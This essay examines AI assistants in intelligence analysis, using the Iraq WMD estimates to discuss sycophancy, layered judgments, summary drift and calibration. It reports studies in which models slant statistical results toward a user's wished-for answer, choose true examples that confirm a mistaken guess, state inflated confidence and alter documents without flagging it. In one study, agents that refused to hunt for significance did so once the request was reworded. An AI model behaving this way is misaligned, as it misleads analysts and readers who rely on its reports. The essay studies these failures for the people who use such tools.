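An analyst with a half-formed theory can now discuss it at any hour with an assistant that has read all the files, which should help if the assistant objects when the theory is weak. The usual training somewhat discourages such objections, because the people who rate the assistant's answers like hearing that they were right. A reward model, which is a second model trained on those ratings to predict how much raters will like an answer, can pick up even a slight preference for agreement.

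Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a small preference for agreement in the ratings can become a large one in the assistant. In their idealised version of training, the probability of each possible answer is multiplied by e^(strength × score), where the strength is how hard the developer pushes toward high scores, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time before this training, and that answers agreeing with the user score half a point higher than answers correcting them. After training at a strength of 2, the model will agree 64% of the time, and at a strength of 4, 83%.

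The effect nearly vanishes if the model was already confident in the correct answer. A model that agreed with the mistake 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time at a strength of 2. Intelligence work rarely has this protection, because most of its important questions have no answer that a model could be confident in.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong answer offered with "I think". For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the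 others. So this kind of training also corrects a good deal of sycophancy. The experiment didn't cover commercial reward models, which may do better or worse.

Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but an intelligence agency would be taking that risk if it tuned its assistant on analysts' ratings of their own conversations.

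Sycophancy is also hard to measure. The common method is to ask a question, ask it again with the user's opinion added, and count how often the answer changes. *BASIL* (2025) objects that the opinion may be evidence, in which case changing the answer is rational. If an analyst in 2002 had told an assistant that the Army's own specialists thought the tubes were too thick for rockets, a sensible assistant would have considered centrifuges somewhat more likely, but it is hard to say how much more. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models yield more readily to a claim attributed to an expert than to the user's own opinion, and more readily on questions that have no single right answer. Step-by-step reasoning usually reduced sycophancy, but in some cases the model went along with the user only when it reasoned.

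### How true examples can mislead

An assistant can mislead a perfectly logical user without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with an imaginary user who follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

The user sees a little evidence, forms a guess and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores the guess and returns examples of how the world really is, which gradually move the user toward the truth. A sycophantic assistant chooses examples to fit the guess, so they carry no information about whether it is right. The user takes them for independent evidence and becomes more confident with each one. Averaged over many such users, each hypothesis is exactly as popular after the conversation as before it, but the users are more confident in the one they started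 with.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the hidden rule is "three even numbers" and a user who has seen 2-4-6 guesses "even numbers rising by two". Even numbers up to 20 make 1,000 possible three-number sequences, of which only eight rise by two. If the assistant returns 8-10-12, a random draw would have produced that example one time in eight under the guess and one time in a thousand under the true rule. A user who believes the example is random should therefore multiply the odds in favour of the wrong guess by 125. A truly random example would have refuted the guess 992 times out of 1,000.

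Batista and Griffiths then tried this on 557 people recruited online. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
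|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel intelligent and correct but did not tell it how to choose sequences. With this version, 11.8% of people found the rule. People using the default chatbot did no better, which suggests that the choice of sequences matters more than the compliments.

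The results on confidence are clear, but those on discovery are weaker. The researchers had predicted that fewer people would find the rule with examples that fit their guess than with examples that contradicted it. The rule was found by 8.4% of people given fitting examples and 14.1% of those given contradicting ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the one that gave contradicting examples, though only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). In the most striking comparison, people found the rule five times as often with random examples as with the default chatbot, but this comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not named it in advance as a test of their theory.

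People also dropped out unevenly. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of those who got random sequences and 1.8% of those who got fitting ones, perhaps because random sequences are frustrating. This probably doesn't explain the large gap in discovery rates. If 16% of the random group were also missing from the discovery figure and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would fall to about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's.

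Surprisingly, random examples did much better than examples chosen to contradict the user's guess. One of the paper's contradicting sequences, 2-8-14, rules out "rising by two" but still fits "rising by equal steps", so the user can move from one wrong guess to another. A random sequence such as 14-2-8 rules out both guesses.

Like the participants in the number puzzle, analysts often tell an assistant what they think and ask for relevant material, although a five-minute puzzle is very different from the intelligence work on Iraq, and analysts also have colleagues and other sources. In the tubes case, an assistant that searched the files for reports relevant to a centrifuge programme could have returned a dozen, all genuine and correctly cited, and an analyst who checked every citation would have found nothing wrong.

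### Advice about quarrels

The best-known study of how sycophancy affects people is about personal life. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used posts from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. It also made them trust the model more and keener to use it again.

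An earlier preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the details of the first two experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who had the other version, which the researchers had told to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and unjustified. The experiment therefore compared flattery with criticism, and neutral advice would presumably have produced ratings somewhere in between.

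These numbers don't carry over to intelligence analysis. Someone describing a quarrel is a party to it, wants to feel like a decent person and has no correct answer to check against, while an analyst asking what a metal tube is for is asking a factual question. But an analyst who has already signed three papers saying that the tubes are for centrifuges also has a personal stake in the answer, which makes the two cases more alike.

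Two of the preprint's other findings seem more likely to apply to analysts. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other chatbot, so they didn't notice its bias. Its answers also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often. An analyst's assistant that did the same would say less about how leaders in Baghdad or Cairo see the situation, and an analyst with a fixed idea most needs to hear that view.

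### The wording of a request

Users can influence the answer without stating an opinion. Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts on Large Language Model Outputs*, added sentences expressing a bias to ordinary test questions and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered less accurately. Those models are long out of date, but Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 later ones on eight biases known from human psychology. The models gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. Confirmation bias was not the worst of the eight, and two of the models, phi-4 and Phi-3.5-mini, showed it only about 1% of the time. But the tests used short scenarios with a fixed set of answers, such as whether to ask for flu or strep medicine. A model that does well on them may still go wrong when it has to choose what evidence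 to collect and how to analyse it.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave models a task closer to an analyst's work. They invented data on 50 hospitals in which mergers raised prices, and gave the same data to 14 models that could run their own statistical analysis. One request was neutral ("I want to determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger), and others were for a particular result ("I want to show that" they do, or that they don't). A competent simple analysis of the data gives an increase of about 2%. When asked to show no increase, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects than with the neutral wording.

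Allen and Peterson argue that even if a user who asks an assistant to "show" something is asking for an advocate, an advocate may present the numbers favorably but shouldn't change them. They are right about analysis in general, and the rule matters even more in intelligence analysis, where the person who reads the estimate never sees the request behind it.

Wording does not always have this effect. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model summaries of four invented studies and asked for a report on each in four different wordings, 30 times per combination. One study had a confounding factor that explained away its apparent result, and the model never misreported it in 120 attempts. But when asked to be brutally critical of a study with a real effect, the model wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 97% of its reports. When asked to find anything significant in a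 study too small to settle the question, it got every report wrong. Unexpectedly, most of these reports said too confidently that there was no effect, although the request invited the model to claim one. Another model scored the reports, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The tone of the reports changed much more often than their facts. A request to look for significance in a large study that had found nothing never changed the stated conclusion, but it changed the tone of 90% of the reports. A reader who skims may remember the tone rather than the conclusion.

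Balani and Panda also describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two AI agents analysed published political science data. The agents refused a direct request for significant results, calling it misconduct. When the researchers presented the same request as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one statistical model after another. Few analysts would ask an assistant to slant an assessment, but many might make a respectable-sounding request that has the same result.

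### The tubes question, asked three ways

Suppose an analyst in September 2002 had an assistant with access to everything the agencies knew about the tubes. The analyst could have asked, "What might these tubes be for, and what evidence would distinguish the possibilities?" The files contained the Department of Energy's assessment, so a competent assistant would have mentioned rockets. It would probably also have suggested comparing the tubes with the rockets Iraq had declared in 1996 and with the Italian Medusa rocket. A table of competing hypotheses would lead an analyst to the same comparison.

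The analyst could instead have asked, "Explain how these tubes would fit into an Iraqi centrifuge programme." An assistant could have given a long answer in which every sentence was true. It could have pointed out that the alloy was strong, and that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had found it technically possible to enrich uranium with tubes of that diameter. It could also have mentioned that a contractor had spun one at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and that Iraq had worked on thick-walled aluminum rotors before the Gulf War.

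The same files showed that Oak Ridge thought the tubes were far from ideal. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this kind to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country building a bomb had ever run that many. An obliging assistant might well leave all this out because it doesn't answer the question of how the tubes would fit.

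Real requests are usually less blatant. An analyst who already believed in the programme would more likely have asked, "What do the tubes tell us about how far Iraq's enrichment work has got?" This question assumes that the enrichment work exists, which is the point in dispute, even though it sounds open-minded. A good assistant would point this out before answering, and would do the same if the request mentioned what a policymaker hoped to hear.

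This is only an illustration, and a current model would know the outcome, as it would with Cuba and India. It should also be compared with what people did. In January 2003 CIA contractors ran further spin tests, and their first results suggested that the tubes were too weak for centrifuges. The CIA questioned the method, and the contractors sent a "correction" that the agency took as proof that the tubes were strong enough. The Department of Energy was not persuaded. The correction may have been sound, but the CIA's questioning resembles a test for sycophancy in which researchers reply to a model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" An assistant would make things worse only if it gave way more easily than the contractors or if analysts consulted it much more often, and the second seems very likely.

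### Whether the tendency is shrinking

Developers know about sycophancy and have reasons to reduce it. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users criticised as sycophantic, and the company has blamed such behaviour on giving too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from an answer's training score when it agrees with a user who is wrong. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. They haven't tested this, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

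The penalty depends on software that can detect agreement. Detection is easy when the user writes "I think the answer is X", but much harder when the question only implies the user's opinion, or when the assistant agrees only by choosing which facts to mention. Developers could therefore make real progress on obvious sycophancy but have little effect on the kind that matters most in the tubes example.

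The evidence on newer and larger models is mixed. Knipper and colleagues found that larger models were usually less biased, while *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found sycophancy in models of every size it tested. Allen and Peterson found that newer models were more accurate when the request was neutral, but shifted further towards the answer the user wanted when it wasn't. They suggest that a more capable model has more opportunity to produce that answer, because it can identify several ways of analysing the data and infer which result the user hopes for.

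Their measure may exaggerate this trend, because it divides the change in a model's estimate by the estimate it gave to the neutral request. If two models both lower their estimates by two percentage points, the one that started near the true figure looks far more compliant than the one that started at 15%. But the estimates of the newest models tested also fell markedly in absolute terms, so the measure can't explain the whole trend. These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. It is reasonable to expect the newest assistants to resist a plainly stated wrong opinion better than their predecessors, but there is much less reason to assume that they resist a loaded question.

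An agency can act before developers settle this. Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in three forms, one neutral, one favouring the hypothesis and one opposing it, and treating any difference between the conclusions as a warning. This takes minutes with an assistant, whereas no one could have asked three teams of contractors to do it in 2002. But the check can only detect bias that comes from how the question is worded. If the files already describe the tubes as centrifuge parts, the assistant may reach the same conclusion all three times because it is repeating what the office wrote last year.

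## Judgments built on earlier judgments

In the fourth conclusion of its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls building on earlier judgments legitimate and often useful, as long as analysts carry the uncertainty forward. The committee found many examples in the October 2002 estimate of analysts failing to do this, a problem called layering, and the clearest example involved trucks.

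### The tanker trucks

From March 2002, analysts studied satellite pictures of trucks carrying material to and from ammunition depots in Iraq. Some of the pictures showed a distinctive tanker, the Samarra-type truck, which had regularly accompanied chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts took the tanker and a few weaker signs to mean that the other trucks were moving chemical munitions. They counted many such shipments and concluded that the Iraqi army already had chemical weapons in its supply system. From this they inferred that Iraq had made the weapons recently, and therefore that it had restarted production and its stockpile had grown.

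The estimate therefore judged that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and three nerve agents, and had added much of its stockpile over the preceding year. Informants had also reported renewed production, but analysts considered none of those reports highly reliable. The analysts told the Senate committee that the judgment rested largely on the truck movements.

The first step was weak. A State Department analyst told the committee that the tanker also served as a water truck for fire safety, and an ammunition depot needs such a truck whether or not any of the ammunition is chemical. The rise in activity was doubtful too. The WMD Commission found that American satellites were photographing the depots more often in 2002, so analysts may have seen more trucks only because they had more pictures.

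The figure for the stockpile's size was also built on earlier judgments. Previous assessments had put it at 100 metric tons or less, based on gaps in Iraq's accounts of what it had made and destroyed. The 2002 estimate treated 100 tons as the minimum and set a new maximum of 500. A State Department analyst thought the calculation behind the 500 was very poor, but didn't file a dissent because "up to" 500 tons seemed plausible.

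After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group inspected two of the depots with the strongest signs of chemical shipments and found no chemical munitions. The US imagery agency reexamined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. These findings removed the support for every later step in the argument.

### Four likely steps

Suppose the argument had four steps: the tankers were there because of chemical weapons, the trucks beside them were carrying such weapons to the army, Iraq had made those weapons recently and not just kept them since the 1980s, and it had made enough to enlarge its stockpile substantially. If each step was 80% likely given the earlier ones (an invented figure), the chance that all four were true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The steps don't have to be independent, because each 80% already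 assumes that the earlier steps are true.

In the probability vocabulary that US agencies use, 41% counts as "unlikely". But a reader who sees only the last step, marked "probably", will think it is 80% likely, and will take it for a fact if the author drops the "probably". Even if every step is carefully worded, somebody has to judge how much doubt has built up and tell the reader. The WMD Commission wanted analysts to say how far a judgment depends on one narrow indicator. That is probably more useful than a number, since nobody in 2002 could have said whether the probability that a tanker meant chemical weapons was 80% or 50%.

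Iraq could also have enlarged its stockpile even if the tankers carried only water, so the full probability that it did is higher than 41%. If there was a 20% chance that it did so when at least one judgment in the chain was wrong, the total is about 53%. The increase is justified only if there is other evidence that is separate and sound. Some analysts who doubted the chemical stockpile changed their minds because of reports about mobile biological weapons plants, most of which came from a fabricator code-named Curveball.

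### What survives a summary

An analyst today might ask an assistant what the agencies know about truck movements at Iraqi depots. Software would search the archive and pass the most relevant documents to the assistant, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant would summarise each document, condense the summaries into a page and draft a judgment from that page. The archive holds the office's finished papers as well as raw reports, and the finished papers may well come up first because they discuss the question in the analyst's terms.

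In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit says this ability to summarise everything known on a topic is too powerful to ignore. It also asks how anyone could verify that the results meet the standards in Directive 203, including traceability to sources.

One imagery report on a depot at al-Musayyib noted that someone had graded the ground around a storage area. The report added that grading is a common fire precaution but could also hide traces of chemical weapons. If the report were shortened three times before the assistant drafted its judgment, and each round had a 20% chance of dropping the remark about fire, the remark would reach the draft only about half the time. Once it was dropped, the assistant could recover it only by going back to the original report.

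People have dropped the same kind of caveat without any software. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that Iraq had scraped the ground at a site to conceal evidence of chemical weapons, and had shipped chemical weapons through it for at least three years. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence learned that speechwriters had based the claim about shipments on a CIA note about "movement activity" there as early as 1999. The underlying intelligence showed only possible chemical shipments, and only in the spring of 2002. An assessment in 2000 had said "We believe that Iraq has chemical agent", but the key judgments in 2002 said simply that Baghdad had chemical weapons. The officer responsible for that section described the sentence as a summary of the main text.

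People also drop qualifiers, so the question is whether models do it more. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles to see whether the summaries made broader claims. It counted three kinds of broadening: applying a result to a whole category instead of the people studied, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

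Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion of this sort, as did 46 of DeepSeek's summaries of them, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. The models rarely narrowed a conclusion (ChatGPT-4o narrowed three and broadened 48), so the errors would be unlikely to cancel out over several rounds of summarising. Summaries that medical experts wrote for a journal digest did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high when models summarised the same articles.

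A change of tense should count as an error in intelligence work because it can make a true statement false, even if most readers see little difference between "the drug lowered blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure." According to the Senate committee, most of what analysts actually knew about Iraq's weapons in 2002 dated from before the 1991 war. Iraq had possessed chemical weapons in the past, but the judgment that it still had them was wrong.

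Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually led them to draw more broad conclusions. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, the number rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Reducing the randomness of a model's wording cut the odds of a broad conclusion by about three quarters. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the ranking is of little use now, but the differences show that an agency can avoid much of the problem by testing models on its own reports before choosing one.

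That study measured a single round of summarising. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test of repeated editing, in which 19 models did long jobs in 52 fields, from computer code to music notation. After 20 interactions, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. The damage came in occasional severe errors rather than steadily, and the models didn't flag them, so an analyst who finds the third draft clean has learned little about the tenth. Longer documents and irrelevant files made the damage worse, and giving the models software tools did not reduce it. The 25% figure may not carry over to intelligence work, because stronger models have appeared since and editing music notation is very different from summarising intelligence. The advice to check late drafts against the original reports probably still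 applies.

### Early guesses in long conversations

Intelligence arrives in pieces, sometimes over months, and an analyst might keep one conversation open and add each report as it comes in. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested something similar by splitting instructions into fragments. In one arithmetic problem, the model had to work out how long Jay would need to make 60 snowballs if he made 20 an hour and two melted every 15 minutes. In the split version, the model first received only the question of how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, then the other facts one at a time. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

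The models gave complete answers too early, filled the gaps in their facts with assumptions, and then relied on those answers when the missing facts arrived. The researchers also found that longer answers contained more assumptions, and they suggest that a model can confuse what the user required with what it wrote earlier. This is layering within a single conversation, since a guess in the second message can become a premise by the sixth.

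Performance also became less consistent. The models' better runs were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. On the task closest to intelligence work, summarising about 20 documents with citations, GPT-4.1's score halved from 26.5 to 13.3 out of 100, while o3's fell only from 30.7 to 26.5.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but perform worse because they misunderstand what the user wants. They report a method that significantly reduces the drop in performance. Their explanation is plausible for the snowball example, where the first message is vague. It is less reassuring for an analyst in 2002, who could have explained the question perfectly and still not have known what the tankers were for.

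These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The October 2026 paper *Where Did We Go Wrong?* reviews the research since then and concludes that models may still rely too heavily on their own earlier mistakes.

Starting a new conversation with all the facts is a simple partial remedy. When Laban and colleagues put all the fragments into one message in a new conversation, the models scored 95% as well as they did with the original instruction. Restating all the facts at the end of a long conversation helped less. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, compared with 91 in a new conversation. GPT-4o had the same facts both times, so its own earlier answers evidently lowered its score. An analyst who receives an important new report should probably start a new conversation.

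A chain of AI agents could have the same weakness with less supervision, because each agent treats the previous one's output as evidence. An agent that lacks a fact may supply one from its training data or invent it, and the next agent cannot easily tell. Air University warns that models sometimes fabricate sources. Estimates of how often this happens in intelligence work are mostly guesses. In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, Dimyanoglu (2026) built a team of AI analysts and answered the title question "Apparently Not", but this is anecdotal evidence from one person's weekend project.

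### When a source turns out to be false

Agencies sometimes discover that a report underlying later judgments was false. In early 2002 the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, brought the Defense Intelligence Agency a defector who described mobile biological laboratories. In May the agency's human intelligence service issued a notice that he was a fabricator. But it didn't recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise which report was his. Within months his claims were back in finished intelligence, and they appeared in the October estimate and then in Powell's speech.

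An official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to prepare the speech, but told the Senate committee that he hadn't realised the speech used the same source. A Defense Department employee working at the CIA did realise, and warned in an email that the source "was deemed a fabricator". The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force took this for hyperbole. Better record-keeping would have helped the first official, and might have helped the deputy chief too, because an official notice is harder to dismiss than a colleague's email.

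Assistants could make it harder to recall a report. If an agency withdraws one, the summaries of it remain, along with anything analysts have drafted from them. Summaries are now so easy to produce that an archive could hold dozens, each worded differently, and a text search would miss some. Telling an assistant mid-conversation to disregard the defector may not work well either, if it has already based answers on his claims.

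Assistants could also make it much easier to recall finished papers that relied on false reports. The WMD Commission complained in 2005 that the agencies had no electronic record of which sources each finished paper had used, so they couldn't tell which papers to correct. An assistant that links every sentence to its source would create such a record as it wrote. When a report proved false, software could list every sentence that depended on it. But the links would have to lead back to the original report, because a citation to last month's summary only adds another layer between the sentence and its source.

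Even perfect links would miss some of the damage. Analysts had thought that the defector corroborated Curveball. Once they knew the defector was lying, they should have trusted Curveball's claims less, even in sentences that never cited the defector. The loss was small in this case, since the CIA later judged that the exile group's sources had a negligible effect on the overall assessments. Curveball's own influence was larger and even harder to trace. His reporting made some analysts more confident that there was a chemical stockpile, although he wasn't reporting on one, so a search for sentences that cited him could have missed his influence on the chemical section.

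### Rebuilding a judgment from the reports

An assistant could also address layering directly by listing the assumptions under a judgment and working out what follows when one of them changes. For the trucks, the list would include that the tankers meant chemical weapons, that the rise in activity was real, and that Iraq had no other reason to move ammunition in 2002. The last assumption was doubtful, because Iraq had reason to expect an American attack. If an analyst then learned that the tankers also served as fire trucks and lowered the probability of the first step from 80% to 40%, the probability of all four steps would fall from 41% to about 20%. The arithmetic is simple, so the assistant would help mainly by finding the assumptions, which analysts seldom list in one place.

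Existing tests give this idea some support. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* cites research in which models struggled to correct their own errors unaided but could often do so when told where the error was. An assistant will therefore probably answer "These tankers are also fire trucks, so what changes?" better than "Is anything wrong with this assessment?" Assistants are also well suited to revising an assessment after a report is withdrawn, because the withdrawal notice identifies the fault. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether assistants can follow a changed assumption through a full intelligence assessment, although it wouldn't be hard to run one on invented cases.

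The results on long conversations suggest a more ambitious use. If models do best with all the facts and none of their own earlier answers, an agency could have an assistant rebuild an important judgment from the raw reports every few months, without seeing the office's earlier conclusions. The drafters of the Iraq estimate had no time to do this by hand, but an assistant could do it overnight. Its version might well be worse than the office's, but somebody would have to explain why the assistant described trucks at ammunition depots, purpose unknown, if the office's paper described renewed production of nerve gas.

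## How certain an assessment sounds and how certain it should be

An estimate can include every necessary caveat and still leave readers too certain. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the US agencies admitted that they had less direct access to the country's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War and knew even less about the programme's current state. This was a serious admission because they had badly misjudged the programme before that war. But it appeared on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme and could have enough material for a weapon within several years.

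The estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the average. The WMD Commission thought that such length discourages people from reading past the key judgments, which carry fewer caveats than the rest of the text, and gives the impression that plenty of evidence supports those judgments.

The articles in the President's Daily Brief were very short but had a similar effect. Their titles were sometimes more alarming than the text, and some articles credited several sources when they relied very heavily on one. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer usually went out as another article, so one person's questions about Iraq could look to other readers like evidence of a growing threat. The Commission suspected that policymakers who had read these articles for months took the estimate as more certain than its drafters intended.

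The drafters also didn't tell the reader that, out of concern that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, they had leaned toward the worst case. The CIA had been more open about its method in a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which it labelled as aggressive "dot-connecting".

### What "serious possibility" meant

Careful wording is little help if readers attach different odds to the words. In March 1951, Sherman Kent's intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds they had in mind. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

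Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave percentages for five expressions. They wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to write "distinctly possible" or "just possible". One of the colleagues Kent called "poets" objected that the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on getting an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of how people understood such words, which found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions.

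The official scale in ODNI's Directive 203 is close to Kent's but stricter about near-certainty.

| Directive 203 | Probability | Kent's nearest term | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | – | – |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
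| Very likely | 80–95% | – | – |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

Analysts may not use the scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. The article calls the scale too fine for judgments about human behaviour and proposes four bands instead of seven. The criticism seems fair for "roughly even chance", which is only ten points wide, but "likely" covers 25 points and requires very little precision. Analysts who write "likely" without a scale in mind have the same problem Kent had in 1951.

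### How likely the event is and how good the evidence is

Directive 203 also separates likelihood, the probability of an event, from confidence, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and hardly anything could change that figure. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a foreign army might also put the chance of a coup at 50%, but one good report could move it to 10% or 90%. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but the analyst should have high confidence in the first figure and low confidence in the second.

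A National Intelligence University paper, which the government released in 2024, shows how easily analysts and readers confuse likelihood with confidence, since the same factors affect both. It gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia and adds that confidence in this is low. The combination makes no sense, because poor evidence can't support near-certainty. Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, a rule that followed complaints from senior readers. But agencies still disagreed about what counts as "high" or "low" confidence, and most products seemed to end up with "moderate".

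In a 2002 estimate, the agencies said they had "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but they didn't define the term. They also called Iraq's pursuit of aluminum tubes "compelling evidence", leaving readers to reconcile the two phrases.

Assistants may add to the confusion because AI researchers use "confidence" for the stated probability that an answer is right, which is closer to what the directive calls likelihood. If an assistant says it is 90% confident that a factory makes missiles, the analyst doesn't know whether the figure is based on ten good reports or one doubtful one.

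### Scoring a set of judgments

A person or a model is well calibrated if the statements it rates 70% likely prove true about 70% of the time. The Brier score, a broader measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, also uses the calibration gap, which is the same average without the squaring. A positive gap means overconfidence. Expected calibration error is the most common measure in AI research, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). To calculate it, researchers group the statements by stated probability, measure how far each group's average probability is from the share of its statements that proved true, and average these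 distances, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose that four analysts judge the same ten statements, and seven of the statements are true.

| Probabilities the analyst gave | Brier score | Calibration gap | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% for all ten | 0.27 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% for the true ones, 20% for the false ones | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

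The analyst who said 95% every time loses only 0.0025 on each true statement but 0.9025 on each false one, and scores worse than the analyst who said 50% every time. The analyst who said 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a policymaker decide which statements to believe. The one who gave 90% and 20% is much more useful, though less well calibrated. An agency comparing assistants should therefore check both whether their probabilities are right on average and whether those probabilities separate true statements from false ones.

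### Whether models know when they are wrong

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports how confident models were in their answers to questions, both in ordinary conditions and when the relevant evidence was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of 2026, was overconfident in both cases. It stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly all its answers. In ordinary conditions, those answers had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right. When the evidence was buried, the figures were 98.4% and 81%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in ordinary conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

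GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence figures fell under "almost certain" on the official scale, when "very likely" would have been right. That is only one band off, but the figure was nearly always 98%, so it doesn't help an analyst choose which answers to check. The model gave a figure below 90% for only five answers in the buried condition, and four of them were wrong. Five answers are too few to prove much, but an analyst would be wise to treat any lower figure from this model as a reason to check the answer.

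Stated confidence can be informative on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it judged it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave each a probability of success and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. In about 71% of pairs made up of one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, the settled one had the higher probability, compared with 50% for random guesses. This is better than it looks, because the model had already excluded the problems it judged too hard for it.

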